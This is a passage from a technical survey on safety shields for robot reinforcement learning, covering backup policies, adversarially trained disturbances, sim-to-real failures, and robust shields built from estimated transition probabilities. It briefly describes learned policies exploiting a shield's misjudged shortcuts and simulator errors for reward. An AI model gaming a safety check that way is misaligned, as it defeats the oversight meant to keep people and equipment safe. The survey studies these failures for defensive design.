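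The proof that the robot stays safe for ever is again by induction. The robot starts in the safe condition, so its first state is recoverable. Suppose its current state is recoverable. If the shield allows the proposed action, the simulation has shown that the next state is recoverable. If the shield blocks the action, the robot takes the next step of an escape that works, and the rest of that escape is still available, so the next state is again recoverable. The simulation can be short even though the guarantee has no time limit, because the robot can remain in the safe condition indefinitely.

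The robot does not have to complete every escape. It can slow down for one step and return to its task as soon as a new check succeeds.

Bastani splits the backup policy into a recovery policy, which brings the robot to rest, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network, because the shield checks its path each time. A poor recovery policy makes the shield block more actions but does not make the robot less safe. The equilibrium policy does need a proof. A robot balancing upright can topple after a tiny push, so Bastani adds a feedback controller and calculates the region where it is guaranteed to work.

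The computation per step grows only linearly with $N$. If the calculation runs out of time, the shield can safely treat the action as unsafe. The same shield can also handle a room with new furniture, provided that the sensors locate the furniture.

### A correct model and a possible escape

Bastani's theorem assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that perception is accurate. If the simulated quadruped stops in 30 centimetres but the real one needs 45, an escape that starts 40 centimetres from the wall will succeed in simulation, but the real robot will hit the wall. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics.

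A related design from control engineering searches for a new escape plan at every step instead of simulating a fixed backup policy. If the proposed action does not fit into a safe plan, the filter modifies it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) call this a predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. Their version uses a model learned from data and allows for uncertainty that varies with the state and action.

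A small model error can put the robot in a state where the search finds no plan, leaving the filter without a safe action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, therefore added a second search that penalises violations of the safety constraints instead of forbidding them. This search always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. They demonstrated this in numerical examples.

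Predictive shields can also block safe actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review of three such methods, points out that they often test whether the robot could carry out the backup manoeuvre, rather than whether its own policy would stay safe. For example, a robot cannot stop in the middle of a jump, so a shield that requires the robot to be able to stop immediately would forbid jumping.

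*Winning a Won Game* (2026) addresses this case with a Go2 that has to cross a 25-centimetre gap. The researchers tested each shield in 1,000 simulated episodes with pushes of up to 30 newtons. With a shield that only avoided failure, the robot rarely completed the jump. A shield that aimed for the far side often got it across, but the robot could still fall on landing. A third shield required the robot to cross, land and remain safe afterwards, and succeeded significantly more often than either of the others. It also got a real Go2 across the gap.

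### Training against an adversary

Simulating a single escape doesn't show what would happen if someone pushed the robot on the way. Testing every possible push is impossible, so Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, trained an opponent to find the worst one. The opponent's pushes represent wind, contact and errors in the simulator. For example, if a real leg is weaker than the simulated one, the robot moves much as if something were pushing against it.

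With the margin $g$ from the previous section, where higher values are more dangerous, the value of this game is

$$V(s) = \max\left\{g(s),\ \min_{a}\ \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}}\ V(f(s,a,d))\right\}$$

The robot chooses action $a$, and the opponent, knowing that choice, picks disturbance $d$ from a set $\mathcal{D}$. The designer decides how large this set is, and it needs to include the disturbances that the robot will meet. If it is too large, however, the robot may have no winning strategy and the shield will block almost everything.

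ISAACS trains three networks together: a backup policy, an adversary and a safety critic. It updates the adversary more often, so the backup policy always faces an opponent adapted to it. It also keeps a selection of earlier adversaries, because a policy that trains only against the latest one may lose the ability to handle earlier ones.

The learned adversary may miss the worst disturbance, so the certified version of the shield does not rely on the adversary. It simulates the escape without disturbances, then calculates, for each point on the path, a surrounding region containing every state the permitted disturbances could produce. If every region avoids the failure set and the robot can make the necessary corrections, the robot stays safe for at least the length of the simulation. If the path also ends in a set of states where the robot can remain safe under any permitted disturbance,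 the guarantee has no time limit.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac tested this on a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to compute the exact worst disturbance. With a 50-step lookahead, the certified shield kept the car safe from all 395 starting states. A shield that simulated only the learned adversary was safe in 99% of runs, and the learned critic alone in 94%. Raising the critic's threshold slightly also made it safe in every run, but an engineer would have to find that threshold before deployment. The certified shield intervened more often than the adversary-only shield. The researchers simply enlarged the disturbance set by 5% to allow for errors in the simplified equations.

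### Quadrupeds pulled by a rope

A quadruped has far more state variables than the car, and certified regions of this kind tend to make a shield overcautious. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) therefore used no certificate in *Gameplay Filters*. Their shield simulates the proposed action followed by one match between the backup policy and the learned adversary, and allows the action if the backup policy reaches a stable, lowered stance without falling.

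The model had 36 state variables, covering the torso and all 12 joints. The adversary could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. The simulated ground was always flat, and the robot failed if anything except its feet touched it. Each match covered three seconds, and a separate computer ran about 3.5 matches per second on one processor core.

The researchers then pulled on a real Ghost Robotics S40 with a rope as it walked towards a goal. In another test, the robot crossed a slope and foam mounds up to 15 centimetres high, which were not in the training model.

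| Shield | Runs without a fall, rope | Tugs withstood | Tugs of up to about 50 N withstood | Runs without a fall, rough ground | Average time to goal, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |
| Learned critic | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |

The "up to about 50 N" column includes tugs as much as 10% over that limit, and the weakest tug that toppled the robot with the gameplay filter was 52.7 N. On rough ground, the filter prevented every fall, but the robot took two and a half times as long to reach the goal as in the successful unshielded runs. By the sampling formula in the previous section, ten successes in ten runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

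On a Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in eight of ten runs with tugs, including all five in which the force stayed within 50 newtons. The manufacturer's walking controller prevented a fall in seven of its ten runs, including all five within 50 newtons. Without the filter, the handmade walking policy fell every time. The filter therefore made a poor controller about as robust as a good commercial one, but the test is too small to show that the filtered controller was better.

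Nguyen and colleagues also compared their backup policy with one trained on random pushes, which seldom hit the worst place at the worst moment. Their policy withstood pulls of 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, while the other withstood only 43 to 72.

In the most revealing test, which was run in simulation, the researchers trained a new adversary to defeat each controller. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% of 1,000 games against random disturbances, but in only 3% of games against the adversary trained to defeat it. The adversary used in training had evidently missed many effective attacks. A fall in a simulated match shows that a permitted disturbance can defeat the robot in the simulator, but a match without a fall is much weaker evidence of safety, because a better adversary might have caused one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise against using the filter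 as the only safeguard in a system where failure would be catastrophic.

*MAGICS* (2024) proves that a modified version of the training converges locally, to a point where small changes to the adversary would not make it more dangerous, though a completely different attack still might be. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the method for robots in a competitive game, with the adversary playing a hostile opponent. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, mentioned in the previous section for its learned opponent, ends an imagined run as soon as it reaches a situation the training data do not support.

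### Shields on humanoids

Several recent humanoid shields control where the robot goes but leave its balance to another controller. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) moved a shield from simulation to a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid with 29 joints. The shield changes only the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the robot's built-in controller moves the legs.

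*Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) also filters speed commands on a G1, by adding a barrier condition to a planner that looks ahead. In a 100-second run, a person steered the robot among obstacles without regard to safety. At one point the gap ahead was too narrow for the robot to walk through facing forwards. A simpler shield would have stopped it there, but the planner turned it sideways and took it through, keeping its outline on the floor within the safe area. The barrier condition covers only that outline, so it does not stop the robot from tripping.

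*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a shield that takes the robot's whole body into account. The shield plans with a simplified model of the robot's motion and allows for the mismatch between that model and the full dynamics. The researchers tested it on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints, in tasks that included balancing on one leg, keeping both hands within set boundaries during tai chi movements, and avoiding obstacles under remote control.

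All these shields need an estimate of the robot's position, and *CBF-RL* (2025) warns that noise in this estimate makes them hard to use on real hardware. It instead uses the barrier function during training, to correct actions and shape the reward, so that the finished policy avoids obstacles without a shield. This removes the separate calculation at every step, but nothing then checks the robot's actions in conditions that the training did not cover.

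## Why policies and shields fail outside the simulator

A policy that avoids every collision in its simulator can still steer a robot into a real table. This can happen because the policy was trained in too few simulated rooms, or because the simulator misrepresents the physics or the camera images. Training makes these errors worse because it reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, even if it works only there. A shield built with the same simulator can fail for the same reasons, often at the same time as the policy.

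### Memorising the training environments

A policy trained in 100 rooms may have learned how to avoid furniture, or only what to do in those 100 rooms. Its training score can be the same in both cases, so only a test in new rooms shows the difference. Researchers call the second case overfitting.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured generalisation with CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates a different level from each random seed. They trained agents on a fixed number of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

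| Training levels | 3-layer network, training levels | 3-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The gap between training and test performance was about 33 percentage points for both networks with 100 training levels, and below 2 points with 16,000. The rules of the game and the level generator were the same throughout, so the agents failed because they had seen too few levels. Some other tasks need many more levels. Agents trained on 1,000 randomly generated mazes solved 92% of those but only 68% of new ones, and the gap closed completely only at 128,000 training mazes.

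Longer training doesn't necessarily help a policy generalise. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on 200 levels of each of several games and compared their scores with those from pressing buttons at random. In the game heist, longer training raised the average score on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels the score did not improve, and Keshari could not distinguish it from random play. The training runs were fairly short, so they don't show the best that current methods can achieve.

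Keshari also found that a small change at deployment can make a policy perform worse than random play. Many policies assign a probability to each action and pick one at random according to those probabilities. In the game miner, such policies scored 5.93 on new levels, compared with 1.17 for random play. The same networks scored only 0.60 when they always took their most probable action. If an engineer tests the random version but deploys the predictable one, the test results don't show how well the deployed policy will perform.

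Recent results for legged robots follow the same pattern. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compared ways of choosing training terrain for several quadrupeds. On the Barkour robot, two methods had similar success rates on randomly generated terrain, 59.0% and 60.1%. On held-out terrains, the first fell to 30.1% and the second to 42.8%, so the scores on random terrain did not predict how much worse one policy would do elsewhere. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), the comparison policies also did much worse on test terrains that combined familiar elements in new ways, such as a climb followed by a jump across a gap.

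Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026), in *ViSiR-Parkour*, found that a quadruped coped better with unfamiliar terrain when its training included more types of terrain. But no list of terrain types covers everything. Similarly, if a designer's room generator never produces glass tables, generating more rooms won't add any.

### Not knowing which world it is in

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that overfitting comes partly from what standard training optimises, as well as from poor recognition, which a better network might solve. They describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map.

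The robot learns to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly. Following the map is then the best strategy in every one of them, so standard training never teaches the robot to look through the windows instead. In a new zoo, it might misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows.

The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the robot's sensors are not hiding anything. The location is uncertain only because the robot has not seen enough maps to learn how to read them all. Ghosh and colleagues treat this ignorance as a hidden part of the state. At the start of each run, chance picks an MDP $M$ from all those consistent with the training data $D$, and the robot is not told which. A good policy maximises the average return over these possibilities:

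$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

They call this an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the probabilities $P(M \mid D)$ are right, $J(\pi)$ equals the expected return in a new environment.

The best policy for this average can differ from the best policy for every individual world. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In world A, going left earns 1 point per step and going right loses 2, and in world B the rewards are reversed. Waiting earns nothing in either. If a robot knows which world it is in, it should never wait. But if it doesn't know and has no memory to help it find out, moving either way loses half a point per step on average, so the best policy is always to wait.

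A robot with a memory can do better by learning from its mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its type. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and sees the same picture again, up to 20 times. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the wrong answer. Versions that changed their answer after a mistake had the same training score but did better on new pictures.

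Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the agent is 64% sure of one and 36% sure of the other. If it always repeats the likelier answer, it makes 20 mistakes in 36% of games, or 7.2 on average. If it switches after a mistake, it averages 0.36. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs, here 4/7 and 3/7. It then averages 0.96 mistakes.

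Our quadruped can gather information by slowing down or taking a second look at something unclear. In a training room that the policy has learned perfectly, this caution only wastes time, so training removes it. In a new room, the quadruped then walks at full speed towards an object it has misidentified.

Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on only 50 levels of a maze game, and its score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of an untrained, random policy. Their own method trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the levels and penalises differences between them. It avoided this decline, and with 200 training levels it clearly outperformed standard training in three of four games. Adding randomness to a policy can also help, but they prove that this can fail badly, because the right amount depends on what remains uncertain after training.

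### Small errors that add up

Even in a familiar room, a simulator with slightly wrong physics can give a misleading estimate of safety. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, bound the difference between a policy's expected discounted cost in reality, $J_C(\pi)$, and in the simulator, $\tilde{J}_C(\pi)$:

$$\left|J_C(\pi) - \tilde{J}_C(\pi)\right| \leq \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

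Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The other two terms use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The starting mismatch $\varepsilon_0$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of starting states. The dynamics mismatch $\varepsilon_T$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with later steps discounted.

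The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice in the dynamics term because an error can occur at any step and can then affect the cost of every later step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, a step in contact with the furniture costs 1, and the simulator starts its runs correctly but has an average mismatch of 1%. The bound is then

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\left(0 + \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.01}\right) = 99$$

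The total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so a policy with no collisions in the simulator could have almost the maximum cost in reality.

This can happen, even though it looks very pessimistic. Suppose the simulated robot always steps over the door sill, while the real one always trips on its first step and then lies against the table forever. The simulator is completely wrong about the first step and right about all the others. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step has 1% of the total weight, so the average mismatch is 1%, but the cost is 0 in simulation and 99 in reality.

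A better bound follows from the stronger assumption that the mismatch is at most 1% for *every* state and action. The real and simulated robots can then be matched so that they are still in the same state after $t$ steps with probability at least $0.99^t$. The difference in cost is then at most about 50, which is still half the maximum. Bringing the bound in the formula down to 1 would require an average mismatch of about 0.01%.

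The bound covers the worst case, in which every error leads to lasting disaster. A real robot can do better, because a walking robot corrects most small errors at its next step. Total variation distance also ignores the size of errors. If a simulator without randomness places each foot one millimetre from where it really lands, the mismatch is 100%, although the robot may still walk well. As and colleagues therefore use a measure that depends on how far apart the predicted states are.

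The bound rules out the argument that a policy must be nearly as safe in reality as in a simulator because the simulator is "99% accurate". To make that argument, an engineer also has to know where the errors occur and whether the robot can recover from them. An engineer cannot get this information from the simulator alone, because $\varepsilon_T$ compares the simulator with the real world. Tangri and Calliess use the bound only to estimate how much real data their safety test will need, and the test remains valid however poor the simulator is.

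### Errors in sensing and timing

The policy can also fail when the physics is right but its observations are wrong. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators may provide complete and exact observations, while real ones are noisy, late or partly blocked. A difference in a camera's resolution or calibration can also change the policy's input even when the scene is the same.

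Software agents that used the language model Qwen3-Next-80B to operate other programs had a reported error rate of 5.5% when users wrote in English and 46.5% when they wrote in Chinese, although the programs were the same. Models in such agents often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right program, but filled in Chinese values where the program required English ones.

Wang and colleagues note that errors in a depth image can hide the shape of the ground from a legged robot, so the robot misjudges where to put its feet. The usual remedy is to add similar noise to the simulated images, but too much noise can make the policy overcautious. Wang and colleagues instead use a second network to turn images from the robot's paired cameras into clean depth images like those in the simulator. The policy then depends on that network working in the real world.

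Delays have a similar effect. If our quadruped walks at 1 metre per second and its camera image is a tenth of a second old, the table is 10 centimetres closer than it appears. Motors also take time to respond, so an action that was right for the observed state may take effect too late.

### Averages that hide the real world

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many simulated versions of the world, which makes it less dependent on any one set of errors. But training usually limits the average cost over these versions. As with the hundred rooms described earlier, the average can be low even if the policy fails every time in one version, and that version may be the one most like the real world.

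A policy can be unsafe even if every simulated world is close to reality. A small example by As and colleagues, given here with specific numbers, proves this. A robot chooses once between a bold and a careful action, then stays permanently in either a harmful state that earns reward or a harmless one that earns none. The safety limit allows a probability of at most 55% of ending up in the harmful state.

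| Action | Chance of the costly state in every simulated world | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 55% | 60% |
| Careful | 50% | 55% |

Training selects the bold action because it gets more reward and stays within the limit in simulation, but the real robot then breaks the limit. Training in more simulated worlds would not help because they all contain the same error. As and colleagues also measured such violations on a real car and a real quadruped, which a later section describes.

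Training led to the wrong choice here because it used all the risk that the simulator appeared to allow. In general, searching for the best policy in a simulator tends to find policies that perform better there than in reality. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all collide in 10% of real crossings, and the simulator's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The candidate with the best estimate will typically appear to collide in only about 3.5% of crossings. With a million candidates, the best will appear to collide in about 0.3%, although it is no safer than the rest. A longer search therefore tends to widen the gap between the selected policy's simulated and real collision rates.

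Real simulator errors cluster in particular situations, such as hard contacts between objects, rather than being random in this way. A training algorithm can learn to steer the robot into those situations, as with the car's imagined jump out of the forbidden area.

### The same failures in a shield

A shield relies on a model, an estimate of the current state, a way of judging actions and a fallback action. Any of these can fail outside the simulator.

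The previous section gave two examples of a wrong model. The car's shield assumed dry-road braking, and the real quadruped slid out of the safe area on a ramp.

Even with a correct model, a shield can fail if its estimate of the state is wrong or out of date. Suppose the quadruped walks towards a table at 1 metre per second, and a predictive shield makes it brake at a distance of 15 centimetres. The robot slows down at 6 m/s² and needs about 8 centimetres to stop, as the model predicts. But if the camera image is a tenth of a second old, the table is really 5 centimetres away when it appears to be 15, and the robot hits it at about 0.63 metres per second. If the policy and the shield rely on the same camera and it fails to detect a glass table, the shield won't stop the policy from walking the robot into it.

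Another weakness of a learned safety critic is that it produces a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that number may look just as definite as usual. In the earlier examples of the M&M's bags and Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, learned shields failed in conditions absent from their training data.

A policy that trains under such a shield may also learn to exploit the shield's errors. If the critic wrongly rates a shortcut past the cabinet as safe, the policy earns extra reward by taking it and will take it more often.

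Finally, the backup policy may no longer work. The shield usually switches to it when little room for error remains, so even a modest loss of grip or motor power can make it fail. The gameplay filter, for instance, usually kept the simulated robot safe against random disturbances, but rarely against an adversary trained to defeat it. A bad backup policy can even cause accidents. On a slippery floor, sudden braking may topple a robot that would have been safe if it had kept walking.

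### Why a perfect simulated record is not enough

Suppose a shielded quadruped completes a million simulated crossings without a collision. By the sampling formula given earlier, we can be 99% confident that its collision rate *in the simulator* is below five in a million. The simulated results would be the same whether the real floor were carpet, polished wood or ice, so we cannot infer from them which floor the robot will meet. On some of these floors, the shield may fail every time.

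Any conclusion about the real robot needs a further assumption that connects the simulator to reality. An engineer might assume that the real dynamics lie within a known set, or that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the test rooms. Data from the real robot can replace part of this assumption, but then the engineer must assume that conditions will stay as they were when the robot collected it.

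The choice of assumption can matter far more than the number of simulated runs. Suppose each crossing takes 500 steps, real and simulated runs start the same way, and the mismatch is at most 0.1% for every state and action. The real and simulated runs then diverge during a crossing with probability at most $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, so the million perfect crossings guarantee only that the real collision rate is below about 40%. If the mismatch is at most 0.001%, the same crossings guarantee a rate of about 0.5% or less, and nearly all of that 0.5% comes from the mismatch.

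## Shields for dynamics estimated from data

Most of the shields described so far that have proofs need a model supplied in advance, and the probabilistic ones also assume that every transition probability is known. Engineers seldom know these probabilities for a real robot, but they can estimate them by trying each action many times and counting the outcomes. A shield that treats the estimates as exact may allow actions that are too dangerous. Engineers can instead calculate a range for each probability and build a shield that is safe for every value in the range.

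### From counts to ranges

Suppose our quadruped takes 1,000 steps forward on the rug and hits the table in 100 of them. The best estimate of the collision probability is 0.1, but the true value could easily be 0.09 or 0.11. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives a margin $\eta$ around the estimate that contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$:

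$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

At 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01, and with $N = 1{,}000$ samples the margin is $\sqrt{5.30/2000} \approx 0.051$. The true probability therefore lies between about 0.05 and 0.15. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

A shield relies on many such ranges, and they all have to be right at once. A floor plan with 400 cells, five actions and five possible outcomes per action has 10,000 transitions. If each range had a 1% chance of being wrong, as many as 100 could be wrong on average. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore divides the permitted error equally among the transitions. For 99% confidence in the whole model, each range may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. With 1,000 samples of each action in each cell, this widens the margin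 from 0.051 to 0.085. Getting back to 0.051 takes about 2,740 samples.

Hoeffding's margin is needlessly wide for rare events. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If the quadruped takes 1,000 steps beside the cabinet without slipping, the upper limit on its slip probability at 99% confidence is 5.1% with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.53% with Clopper-Pearson. Dividing the 1% error probability among 10,000 transitions raises the Clopper-Pearson limit to 1.4%.

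### The worst world that fits the data

The ranges define a robust MDP, which is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat it as a game. The robot chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses the probabilities within the ranges that make failure most likely. Outside the failure set, the smallest failure probability the robot can ensure against this adversary satisfies

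$$\beta(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that fits the ranges. This is the earlier equation for the minimal failure probability with a worst case added, and a version of value iteration solves it.

In the earlier rug example, walking on led to the table with probability 0.1, to clear floor with probability 0.4 and back to the rug with probability 0.5. Jumping aside hit the sofa with probability 0.3. If these numbers are estimates, the adversary moves as much probability as it can from the clear floor to the furniture:

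| Margin on each probability | Worst-case risk of walking on | Worst-case risk of jumping aside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.051 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.085 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

If the limit is 0.25, a shield that trusts the estimates accepts the rug, but a robust shield rejects it with either margin.

Small uncertainties also add up over a long walk. After 1,000 steps without a slip, the slip probability could still be 1.4% per step, which gives a worst-case risk of 77% over 100 steps beside the cabinet. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 28,000 samples without a slip for each action the robot uses there.

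The shield itself works like the earlier one with risk budgets, where $q$ is the robot's current budget and $q(s')$ is its budget in a possible next state. The shield now requires

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,q(s') \leq q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \geq \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

so the average budget must not rise even under the worst probabilities in the set.

### What the confidence refers to

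Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy that obeys this shield keeps its failure probability within the limit in every MDP in the set. The guarantee therefore also holds for the real system if the true probabilities lie in the set. They do so with confidence at least $1 - \psi\tau$, where $\psi$ is the number of transitions and $\tau$ is the error probability of each range.

The confidence refers to the samples used to build the shield, not to the robot's later runs. Suppose a shield limits the failure probability to 5% with 95% confidence. If many teams collected their own data, at most about one in twenty would get a range that misses the true value, and that team's shield would have no guarantee. With any other team's shield, any policy would fail in at most 5% of runs. A run with a newly built shield therefore fails with probability at most $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05$,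 or 9.75%. The guarantee covers both training and deployment from the first shielded action, because the shield is complete before either begins.

Counting observed transitions can never prove that an outcome is impossible, so the method needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every real transition. With $p_{\min}$, the program can rule out unobserved outcomes only once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$. If an engineer sets $p_{\min}$ to 1% but the robot slips once in a thousand steps, the model may leave out the slip.

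With enough data, the shield also reduces reward only slightly. As the ranges shrink, the reward of the best shielded policy approaches that of the best safe policy for the true MDP, provided that some policy stays strictly below the risk limit even in the worst case.

### Safety and reward as the samples grow

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state and 95% confidence in the whole model. In one of them, Pac-Man had to collect coins while keeping the probability of being caught below 5%. The safety model ignored the coins and recorded only the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, which reduced it to 4,624 states.

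With few samples, the robust shields stayed well within the safety limit but earned less reward. With more samples, their reward approached that of a shield with the exact probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward when samples were few, but it frequently broke the safety limit with small and moderate samples. In a version of Pac-Man with slippery movement, the smallest samples gave probability ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit, so none could be tested.

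The robust shields met the required safety level in the tests, but each test ran only 15 episodes on each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes passed without a failure, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. The evidence for the 5% limit in Pac-Man therefore comes mainly from the theorem.

### Where the first data come from

The robot can learn how dangerous it is to step towards the cabinet only by taking that step, but a cautious shield blocks the step until data show that it is safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a simulator with the same transition probabilities as the true MDP, in which the program can try every action in every state without harm. One of their grid worlds has 225 cells and five actions, and the largest sample contains 22.5 million steps. A real robot would have to take many of those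 steps next to a bomb, and at one step per second it would need about 260 days to collect the sample.

Galesloot and colleagues instead build the shield from a log of an existing policy's behaviour. They prove that, with a chosen confidence over the log, every action the shield allows leaves the robot with a failure probability of at most $\theta$ if it then behaves as safely as possible. This guarantee holds from the first action after the shield is built. It does not limit the total risk of a run, because the shield does not account for risks the robot has already taken, as with the two shortcuts on the way to the doorway. It also assumes that the engineer knows which transitions can occur and that every state has at least one sufficiently safe action.

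Over 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the shield helped most when the log was small. In a Pac-Man maze, the average return over the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average over all unshielded runs, whatever the size of the log. On a frozen lake with holes, policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

Collecting the log must itself be acceptably safe. In the Pac-Man tests, the log came from an equal mixture of a sensible policy and random moves, which would be a bad way to collect data with a real robot. A cautious human operator would collect data more safely, but the ranges would stay wide for any action the operator never tried.

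Brorholt and colleagues collect data while the robot learns and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. They found that a cautious shield could block the actions that would provide the data needed to improve it. Suppose the limit on risk is 20%, and the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%. A robust shield blocks the action, so the robot can't find out if the true risk is below the limit, at 12% for example. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action. Their main version keeps the robust shield but lets the learner take a random action with probability 5% at each step, even if the shield would block it. In two of the five test environments, the learner found worse routes when these random actions had to obey the shield.

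This supplies the missing data, but about five actions in a run of 100 steps are then random, some of which may be unsafe, so the method does not guarantee safety during training. Most of the experiments also use ranges with no stated confidence for a finite number of samples. These ranges converge to the true probabilities only if the robot keeps trying every transition. In a task where the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, the final unshielded policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 3.9% under the adaptive shield and 4.5% under a shield with the exact probabilities. The rewards were 30.4, 8.3 and 19.9 respectively, so the agent earned less than half as much under the adaptive shield as under the exact one.

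A robust shield can even keep the robot on a bad route. In an aircraft task, the learner first found an imperfect route and gathered a lot of data about it, which narrowed the ranges for that route. The shield then rated this route safer than less familiar ones and forced the aircraft to stay on it, even when a safer route might have existed.

### Learning an automaton from accidents

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model. Their program records every sequence of actions and outcomes in a tree, then merges points that seem to lead to the same behaviour. This produces an automaton like the one an engineer would write for the water tank. The program solves the safety game on this automaton to produce a shield, and repeats the process as more data arrive.

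Merging lets the shield anticipate accidents. If the robot has hit a wall after one sequence of moves, and another sequence seems to lead to the same situation, the shield can block the final step before the robot tries it. But merging too readily can make safe actions look dangerous, so the program merges two points only if the events that follow them match for long enough. It also treats untested actions as safe so that the robot can explore. The robot may therefore have to have one accident of each kind before the shield can prevent others like it.

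The safety theorem guarantees that the shield prevents every violation once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. This is certain only in the limit, after the learner has explored all the actions the shield allows in episodes long enough to reach every state. The theorem does not specify how many episodes are needed before an engineer can rely on it. The method also assumes that the robot's action and the environment's observed action together determine the outcome, so Waga and colleagues removed all other randomness from their test environments.

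With the method, a simulated racing car spun out in about 77% fewer training episodes than it did without a shield. In a small grid with another moving robot, undesired episodes fell by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623. The best policy trained with the shield was also less safe in that grid, avoiding accidents in 73% of test episodes compared with 80% for ordinary training.

### Simulating the next few steps in a learned model

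A table or automaton becomes too large when the robot works from camera images. Approximate model-based shielding uses a learned world model to simulate many short futures under the current policy. If too many contain a violation, the shield switches to a backup policy. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extended the approach to continuous states and actions.

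They calculate how many simulated futures the shield needs. To estimate the probability of a violation to within $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, it must sample

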